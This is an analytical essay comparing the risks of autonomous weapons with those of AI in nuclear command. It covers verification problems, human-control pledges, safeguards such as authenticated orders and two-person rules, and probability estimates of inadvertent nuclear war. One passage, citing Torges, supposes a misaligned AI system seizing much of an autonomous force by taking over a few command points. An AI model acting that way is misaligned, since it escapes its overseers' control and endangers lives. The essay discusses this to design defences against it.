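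Anthropic tried to restrain the Pentagon through its licensing terms. It refused to license its AI models for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until it could be sure they wouldn't misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and reached a deal with OpenAI, though it had six months to remove Anthropic's models from its systems. Hiebert cites legal experts who expected the government's case to fail in court.

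The Pentagon's position has some merit. Voters can hold a government, but not a software company, responsible for a war, and commanders don't want to discover during an operation that a supplier forbids what they are doing. Yet the speed of the OpenAI deal suggests that one company's refusal is a weak restraint when its competitors are willing to sell. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University quoted by Hiebert, fears a "race to the bottom" that would spread to rival countries.

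A refusal by every leading AI company would still leave many autonomous weapons unaffected. The Harpy needs no modern AI, and the drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia used computers costing a few hundred dollars. Such a refusal would matter more for software that plans campaigns or directs many weapons at once.

### Why compliance is hard to check

Arms control inspectors can count missile silos because silos are large and take months to build, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone is autonomous. A remotely piloted drone with terminal guidance already has a camera, a computer and software that can follow a target. Engineers might only have to add a program that picks the target to make it an autonomous weapon. Even if inspectors found permitted software on 10,000 drones, the army could install a different version within hours.

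Inspecting the software would also reveal how to defeat the weapon. An enemy who learned from an inspection that the weapon recognises tanks by the shape of their turrets could disguise the turrets. A ban on the hardware would be easier to check but would remove navigation and terminal guidance, which armies want even when a person chooses the target.

States could instead keep tamper-proof records showing who approved each attack and when, and open them to inspectors after a disputed incident. But a government could withhold or forge the records, and a drone attacking under jamming might be unable to transmit them. Rules about visible behaviour are easier to verify. For example, if states agreed to keep armed uncrewed vessels a certain distance from a border, satellites and patrols could detect a violation without anyone inspecting the code.

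Promises about nuclear command are at least as hard to verify as promises about autonomous weapons, because no government will let a rival examine the systems it depends on for retaliation. But far fewer states are involved, and none of them wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political understanding with no means of verification. The other nuclear-armed states' positions vary.

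| State | Public position |
|---|---|
| United States | A 2022 policy keeps a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions; a law from December 2024 says AI should not compromise the need for positive human action |
| United Kingdom | Human political control at all times, whatever the use of AI |
| France | Joined the United States and Britain in a 2022 pledge of human control |
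| China | The 2024 understanding with the United States |
| Russia | Its doctrine reserves the decision for the president |
| India | Its doctrine lets only civilian political leaders authorise retaliation |
| Pakistan | A command authority chaired by the prime minister controls nuclear weapons |
| Israel | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | A 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un command, but provides for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers the command system |

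The positions listed for Russia, India and Pakistan specify who decides on nuclear use but do not mention AI. North Korea's law is the most worrying, although the word "automatic" in it may refer to officers following orders issued in advance rather than to a machine.

The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. That is broader than the understanding between Biden and Xi, which mentions only the decision itself. The pledge could extend to early warning and advice, depending on what a government considers critical.

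In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia voted against it, and none of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty voted in favour. The nuclear powers seem more willing to make their own commitments than to accept commitments written by other states.

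Wording is a further obstacle. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds broad agreement that people should control nuclear decisions, but no clear agreement on which actions this covers. In China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software and technical systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for planning, decisions and managing forces. If both governments promised to keep AI out of it, they might be promising different things.

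### What a human-control pledge leaves open

Suppose a government has pledged that a human will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Its software reports an attack with "99% confidence", recommends one of three strikes and gives the president 90 seconds to respond. If the president approves a strike, the government has kept its pledge. It would also have kept it if the president had first spent ten minutes with advisers comparing satellite and radar data, although a false alarm would be far less likely to cause a war in that case.

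The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would involve if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to decide without them. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the general principle of human control into operational safeguards. The following rules are possible examples of such safeguards.

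| What the pledge leaves open | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| What the leader sees | Briefings identify conclusions produced by AI and show the evidence behind them |
| How long the leader has | No launch plan depends on acting before a second kind of sensor confirms the attack |
| Who checks the software | A separate team assesses each warning without using it |
| Which options appear | Every list includes waiting and contacting the other side |

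Military planners could object to each of these. A country that waits for radar could lose its land-based missiles if the attack is real. A separate team needs staff and may disagree with the software when there is no time to resolve the disagreement. Su and colleagues also note that some states fear missing a stealthy or very fast attack, which gives them a reason to use more AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the commander of US nuclear forces said in 2024 that advanced AI and data analysis provided "decision advantage" and improved deterrence.

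These objections are strongest for a state that doubts its forces would survive an attack. A state with secure submarines gives up less by accepting such rules.

### Safeguards that could work in both domains

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) suggests applying safeguards from nuclear command to autonomous forces. Armies have always relied on soldiers who can question or refuse a terrible order. If obedient machines replace most of these soldiers, a hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI system (one pursuing goals its owners did not intend) might be able to control much of the force by taking over only a few points in the command system.

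Authenticating orders is the simplest safeguard. The sender attaches a code that only someone with a secret key can produce, and the weapon checks it before acting. This stops an outsider from forging an order or altering a genuine one. It doesn't help if a president issues a genuine order because of a false alarm, or if a decoy transmitter attracts a Harpy that its users have properly activated.

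Jamming may cut off an autonomous drone that is already searching for targets, whereas a nuclear missile normally stays in its silo if no order arrives. The drone's owner could program it to stop attacking unless it receives a fresh authenticated order every 30 minutes. Commanders would object that an enemy could then stop the whole fleet from attacking by jamming it, and resistance to jamming is a main reason to buy such weapons. A time limit set before launch would be a reasonable compromise, because it needs no radio link.

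Torges also recommends limiting how much force any one point can control. If one control centre directs 1,000 drones and has a 1% chance of being hacked each year, the expected number of hijacked drones is ten a year. The expected number is the same for ten centres that each control 100 drones and have the same risk. The chance of at least one hack rises to almost 10%, but a hacker could no longer seize the entire fleet unless the centres shared a weakness. A rival is more likely to believe that an attack was a mistake if it involves 100 drones rather than 1,000, so more frequent but smaller failures may be worth accepting. Commanders might reply that dividing a fleet makes it harder to coordinate an attack.

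Two-person rules guard against a rogue or mistaken individual. American missile crews need two officers to launch, although the president can order a nuclear attack alone. For autonomous weapons, two people could approve activation, the area and the types of target, without approving every attack. If each had a 1% chance of accepting a bad plan and they judged independently, they would both accept one bad plan in 10,000. But if half of each person's errors came from a misleading display that fooled both, they would both accept about one in 200.

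Commanders have good reason to welcome authentication and limits on what a hacker can reach, because these protect their own control. Torges expects more resistance to rules that require someone else's agreement, because these constrain the commander, who usually has to consent to the rules. Getting that agreement also takes time, and a second officer may be dead or out of contact. Such rules are therefore easier to justify for sending a fleet into a contested area than for defending a ship against incoming missiles.

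Governments can use fail-safe reviews to look for weaknesses in all of these arrangements. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks for ways that nuclear weapons might be used by accident, inadvertently or without authorization. The United States completed one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The group wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that consider AI, because earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that people remain central to decisions.

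Reviewers of an autonomous fleet could ask similar questions, such as what happens when the fleet's radio link fails or a rival's weapons react to the fleet. States would find reviews easier to accept than inspections because they wouldn't have to reveal the findings. But rivals couldn't tell whether a state had done a thorough review or fixed the faults it found.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

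The proposed agreement on autonomous incidents would address encounters between rival forces. It is modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and near-misses between their ships and aircraft. The 1972 agreement required crews to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles. The two navies shared information about incidents and met every year to discuss them. Neither side had to give up any weapons.

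A version for autonomous systems could set minimum distances, standard warning signals and rules for recovering a lost vessel. In 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an unarmed American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later, after a diplomatic protest. States could also agree to report a malfunction immediately and preserve the data for a joint inquiry. These measures would help most in cases like Sacks's imagined blockade, in which a captain doesn't know where an uncrewed vessel's firing limit is.

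Machines could follow some of these rules more consistently than crews do, but opponents can exploit predictable behaviour. If an uncrewed vessel always turns away at 500 metres, a rival could use a few fishing boats to push it out of disputed waters. Its owner might then shorten the distance or secretly program exceptions. Armed forces may also refuse to disclose when a vessel is operating autonomously, because an opponent who knows that no person is supervising it could try to confuse or capture it.

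The 1972 agreement worked partly because both navies wanted to avoid accidents. A government that uses dangerous encounters to press a territorial claim has less interest in such rules. Even then, a government that had reported malfunctions honestly in peacetime would be easier to believe if it reported one in a crisis.

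## How the two risks compare

A war set off by autonomous weapons would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear war, but many more governments could start one. Comparing the two risks means weighing how often each might happen against how bad it could be, with little experience to base the estimates on.

| | Autonomous weapons | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the systems | Major and minor powers, perhaps some armed groups | At most nine states, few of which confirm any use |
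| How often they operate | Probably often in Ukraine, but nobody has a reliable count | Warning systems run constantly, but no leader has launched because of a warning |
| Chance that one failure spreads | Tiny for most failures, higher where rival forces are close together | Low in calm times, because people check alarms, and higher in a crisis |
| Possible deaths | A few in an accident, hundreds of thousands in a large war | Tens or hundreds of millions |
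| Stopping the harm | Commanders can stop sending weapons, and leaders can agree to a ceasefire | Nobody can recall a missile after launch |
| Finding errors early | Tests and daily use reveal common faults, but not how rival fleets would interact | False alarms reveal some faults, but no warning system has faced a real nuclear attack |

Even the number of users is uncertain. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition common in Ukraine that reportedly selects its own targets. Outsiders can at least examine the wreckage of a Lancet, whereas software in a nuclear command post is much easier to hide.

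In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked forecasters with strong track records whether the United States and China would put neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, in their nuclear command systems. The forecasters estimated a 20% chance that the United States would do so by 2028 and that the public would know by 2038, and a 15% chance for China. One forecaster thought adoption was more likely in China (70%) than in the United States (60%), but saw only a 15% chance that the public would find out about adoption in China.

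The two risks are best compared by multiplying how often failures happen by the chance that one escalates. If autonomous weapons attacked the wrong target 10,000 times a year, and one in a million of those mistakes started a war, the chance of war would be about 1% a year. If a serious false nuclear alarm happened once every ten years, and one in 1,000 led to a launch, the chance of a launch would be 0.01% a year. Autonomous weapons could therefore be the more likely cause of a war even if each of their failures were a thousand times less likely to start one than a false nuclear alarm.

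Frequent use also helps engineers find faults. If a fault causes one wrong attack in 1,000, it should appear about ten times in 10,000 strikes. But even thousands of strikes on tanks would not show how two rival fleets react to each other. The failures most likely to start a war may therefore be about as hard to find in autonomous weapons as in nuclear warning systems.

Leaders usually have months or years to stop a conventional war, though they often don't. After a mistaken nuclear launch, the government responsible would have at most half an hour to telephone the target country and persuade it not to retaliate.

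### Estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated how likely the United States or Russia is to launch nuclear weapons in the mistaken belief that the other has attacked. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that have to combine to produce a disaster, which engineers also use for nuclear power plants. In simplified form, the main path has four steps:

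1. A sensor reports a possible attack. American records show between 43 and 255 such reports a year from 1977 to 1983.
2. A second kind of sensor seems to confirm the report. In those years this happened either twice a year or not at all.
3. Officers take the warning seriously enough to bring it to the country's leader.
4. The leader orders a launch before anyone discovers the mistake.

Multiplying the yearly number of alarms at step 2 by the chances of steps 3 and 4 gives the yearly rate of mistaken launches. In a crisis, an alarm that operators cannot explain in time may also reach the leader without confirmation from a second sensor. The model's most likely rate for crises as severe as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is one every 50 years, each lasting 13 to 30 days. Because most of these inputs are uncertain, Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible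 ranges.

The median result was a 0.9% chance of inadvertent nuclear war each year, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders never believe a warning outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the 90% range becomes 0.001% to 5%.

The weakest input is the last step, because no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every launch probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjusted for the alarms that had not led to a launch. With this method, one such alarm gives an average launch probability of 1 in 3, and ten give 1 in 12. They knew of only one alarm that had made a leader consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. They accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, but the model also omits many ways the systems could fail.

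History provides only a loose check. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war is good evidence only against a yearly risk above about 8%. Extending the calculation to 2026 lowers that limit to about 6%.

Surveys don't need a detailed model, but they depend on judgment. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction. The median expert put the chance of an inadvertent nuclear detonation by 2030 at 1.3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.1%. Both groups also estimated the chance that nuclear weapons, used deliberately or inadvertently, would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The table converts their answers to approximate yearly rates.

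| Source | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | Inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war | 0.9% (range 0.02–7%) |
| Barrett and colleagues, crises only | Inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war | 0.3% (range 0.001–5%) |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Inadvertent detonation by any state | About 0.2% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Inadvertent detonation by any state | About 0.02% |
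| Williams and colleagues, experts | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million, any cause | About 0.2% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million, any cause | About 0.05% |

Barrett and colleagues also cite an estimate by Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has written about nuclear risk, that the chance of a US–Russian nuclear war from all causes is roughly 1% a year.

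Some specialists think any such figure is premature. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and collects 60 historical incidents, but gives no probability because calculating one would take too much guesswork. Historians disagree about how close the incidents came to war. In 1962, American forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its commander ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and only another officer's refusal prevented a launch. By other accounts, the submarine never came close to firing.

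The model doesn't include AI, so it estimates the risk of inadvertent war before AI, which AI could increase or reduce. If AI made such a war a tenth more or less likely than the median estimate of 0.9% a year, the annual probability would rise or fall by 0.09 percentage points.

### The missing estimate for autonomous weapons

No one appears to have published a credible estimate of the yearly chance that autonomous weapons will cause a war. The closest figure is from a May and June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median AI expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Respondents most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. But an event with 50 deaths is far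 smaller than a war, and the military category includes decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

A fault tree for autonomous weapons would need the number of weapons on patrol, how often they attack by mistake, and how often the other side retaliates. Armed forces keep the first two secret, and the third depends on who the rivals and victims are. Researchers would also have to decide when a weapon has caused a war. If two governments that already wanted to fight went to war after a drone malfunctioned, the malfunction might have affected only when the war started.

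### A calculation with invented numbers

Multiplying the chance of an event by the number of people it would kill gives its expected deaths, which puts both risks on one scale. The inputs here are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that autonomous weapons cause a war that kills 100,000 people. That gives 1,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose there is also a 0.01% chance each year that AI in nuclear command causes a nuclear war that kills 100 million. That gives 10,000 expected deaths a year, ten times as many.

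But some wars caused by autonomous weapons might become nuclear. If 1% did, the yearly chance of nuclear war by that path would also be 0.01%, adding 10,000 expected deaths. Autonomous weapons would then account for 11,000 expected deaths, slightly more than AI in nuclear command. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Autonomous weapons | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
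| None | 11,000 | 10,000 |
| Yearly chance of an autonomy-caused war is 0.1% | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| The conventional war kills 1 million | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% of autonomy-caused wars become nuclear | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% of autonomy-caused wars become nuclear | 101,000 | 10,000 |
| Yearly chance of a nuclear-command failure is 0.001% | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| Yearly chance of a nuclear-command failure is 0.1% | 11,000 | 100,000 |
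| Every nuclear war kills 10 million | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Every nuclear war kills 1 billion | 101,000 | 100,000 |
| Nuclear wars that grow out of conventional ones kill 1 million, mistaken launches 100 million | 1,100 | 10,000 |

The number of people a nuclear war would kill hardly affects the ranking, as long as it is the same for both paths. The chances matter much more. If *w* is the yearly chance of an autonomy-caused war, *s* the share of those wars that become nuclear, *n* the yearly chance of a nuclear-command failure, and *c* and *N* the deaths in a conventional and a nuclear war, autonomous weapons are the larger risk when:

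*w*(*s* + *c*/*N*) > *n*

With the original numbers, autonomy-caused wars are the larger risk if more than 0.9% of them become nuclear. Nobody knows whether the share is above or below that, and it depends heavily on who is fighting. If one in ten such wars were between nuclear-armed rivals, and one in ten of those became nuclear, the share would be 1%. A war between two states without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies would contribute almost nothing.

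Experts disagree widely about this kind of escalation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which 36 experts estimated how far various crises might go. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and involved the United States and either China, Russia or North Korea. For one of the China scenarios, estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on an American state differed by 20 orders of magnitude, partly because small disagreements about each step multiply. If escalation takes five steps, an expert who gives each step a 10% chance gets an overall chance of one in 100,000, while an expert who gives each step 1% gets one in ten billion.

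The same experts were more hopeful about stopping a nuclear war once it had begun. About two-thirds of their answers rated the war more likely to end after the adversary's first nuclear use than after American nuclear use, and least likely to reach the American states. This supports the last row of the table, where nuclear wars that grow out of conventional ones stay fairly small. A mistaken launch could be larger from the start, because a leader who believes that hundreds of missiles are coming has a reason to fire many at once. However, the experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues did not assume that it would be. Their median forecast gave a 5% chance of 10 million deaths by 2045, and an inadvertent detonation by 2030 would raise that to only about 15%.

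The 0.01% chance of a nuclear-command failure is also hard to defend. It is below Barrett and colleagues' main range and inside their range for crises alone, but both ranges cover false alarms of every kind, and the calculation should include only the risk that AI adds. Adding 0.01 percentage points would raise their median estimate of the chance of inadvertent nuclear war by about 1% in relative terms. If better software prevented more mistaken launches than it caused, the added risk would be negative, and AI in nuclear command would save lives on average.

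### The arguments over priority

People who would put autonomous weapons first can point out that armies already use them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare these weapons with superintelligent AI, not with AI in nuclear command, but part of their argument applies here too. They say the danger from autonomous weapons requires fewer assumptions about future technology, and that small conflicts between well-matched rivals may grow into larger wars. A large conventional war can create a nuclear crisis without any AI in nuclear command. The journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie Endowment cites, reports that in late 2022 American intelligence saw a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson.

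Autonomous weapons may also be the more neglected problem. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for charitable donors, argues that the largest campaign groups concentrate on humanitarian harm and pay less attention to escalation. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a one-day workshop on measures to build confidence between states with such weapons. One participant believed that people spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before. This is one person's impression of a project that Founders Pledge had funded, but it suggests that a little more work could make a large difference. By contrast, nuclear command has had specialists since the 1950s, and several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control.

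The argument that AI in nuclear command is the greater risk rests mainly on the size of the possible disaster. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, calls AI in the command and control of nuclear arsenals the gravest risk from military AI. She thinks it could cause more false alarms, open new routes for cyberattacks and make states less confident that they could retaliate. One failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and in some countries it might have to mislead only one person. SIPRI notes that a single leader can order a nuclear strike in the United States, Russia and France, while China may require a collective decision.

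Persuading nine governments to keep certain software out of their nuclear command systems is hard, but probably easier than restraining every army that can buy a drone and a cheap computer. Keeping AI out is also easier than removing it once officers depend on it. A small chance of success could therefore justify a lot of effort. But there is little public evidence that AI has reached the most dangerous parts of nuclear command, so some of that effort might go into preventing something no government intends to do.

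The two risks are linked, although both arguments treat them as separate. Founders Pledge describes autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" because they could make great-power war and nuclear war more likely. They could do this by threatening nuclear forces directly or simply by making crises more common. In Barrett and colleagues' model, crises account for about half of the average risk of inadvertent nuclear war, although under the model's assumptions they take up less than 0.2% of the time. If autonomous weapons doubled the number of crises, the average risk in the model would rise by about half, even with no change to nuclear warning systems. If leaders would believe false alarms only in a crisis, the risk would roughly double.

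If a war caused by autonomous weapons leads to a mistaken nuclear launch, it is unclear which risk the deaths should be counted under. Suppose the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.005% in a calm year and 0.5% in a year with such a war. With one war year a century, the average is about 0.01% a year, and about half of that comes from the war year. An analyst could attribute the deaths from a launch in that year to the nuclear software that gave the false alarm or to the weapons that started the war, but adding them to both totals would count them twice.

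AI in nuclear command can in turn affect conventional disputes and demand for autonomous weapons. A government that trusts AI to detect any nuclear attack in time may feel safer and take more risks in a conventional dispute. If a nuclear-armed state gives launch authority to a machine, rival neighbours may buy autonomous weapons to find its missiles.

For anyone deciding where to spend money or political effort, how much a further measure would reduce each risk matters more than how large the risk is. Better crisis communication between leaders could help after either a drone's mistake or a false alarm. In a survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought that a secure network linking all the nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster thought 15%. Some of the most useful measures may have nothing to do with AI. In Barrett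 and colleagues' model, the median risk falls from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time to check a warning. That reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 times the 0.01% in the calculation.

### Whether to count expected deaths

Expected deaths are easy to calculate and give every life equal weight. By this measure, a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths is as bad as a 0.001% chance of 100 million. Many people would consider the second risk worse, because a country can rebuild after 100,000 deaths, while a disaster that kills 100 million could also destroy the governments, farms and hospitals that survivors would need.

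Barrett and colleagues write that a large US–Russian nuclear war could severely reduce food production for years and might lead to the collapse of civilisation or even human extinction. If one nuclear war in 1,000 ended in extinction, a 0.01% yearly chance of nuclear war would mean a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, that adds 800 expected deaths a year, which is small beside the 10,000 already counted. But extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If each person never born counts as a death, and 800 billion people would otherwise have been born, that adds 80,000 a year, which outweighs everything else.

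Philosophers disagree about whether to count people who may never exist, but this matters less here than it might seem. Extinction would be just as permanent whether the nuclear war began with a false alarm or a clash between two fleets of autonomous vessels. Giving extinction more weight makes nuclear war a higher priority relative to conventional war. It favours work on nuclear command over work on autonomous weapons only if mistaken launches are more likely than nuclear escalation from autonomous weapons, or tend to cause larger wars.

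Expected deaths also depend on the average of the risk estimates, which a few high ones can dominate. If one expert puts the yearly chance of nuclear war at 1% and another at 0.0001%, the average is about 0.5%, and the second expert has almost no influence on it. Barrett and colleagues' mean of 2% is more than twice their median for the same reason. The problem is worse for extinction risks, because multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous number of future lives can justify almost any policy.

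A government could instead set a limit on the chance of an irrecoverable disaster, and count expected deaths only when choosing between policies that stay within it. The limit would have to be strict, because small yearly risks add up. A constant risk of 0.01% a year comes to about 1% over a century, and 0.9% a year comes to about 60%. But no government could show it had met such a limit, because the top of the best-known published range is 350 times the bottom.
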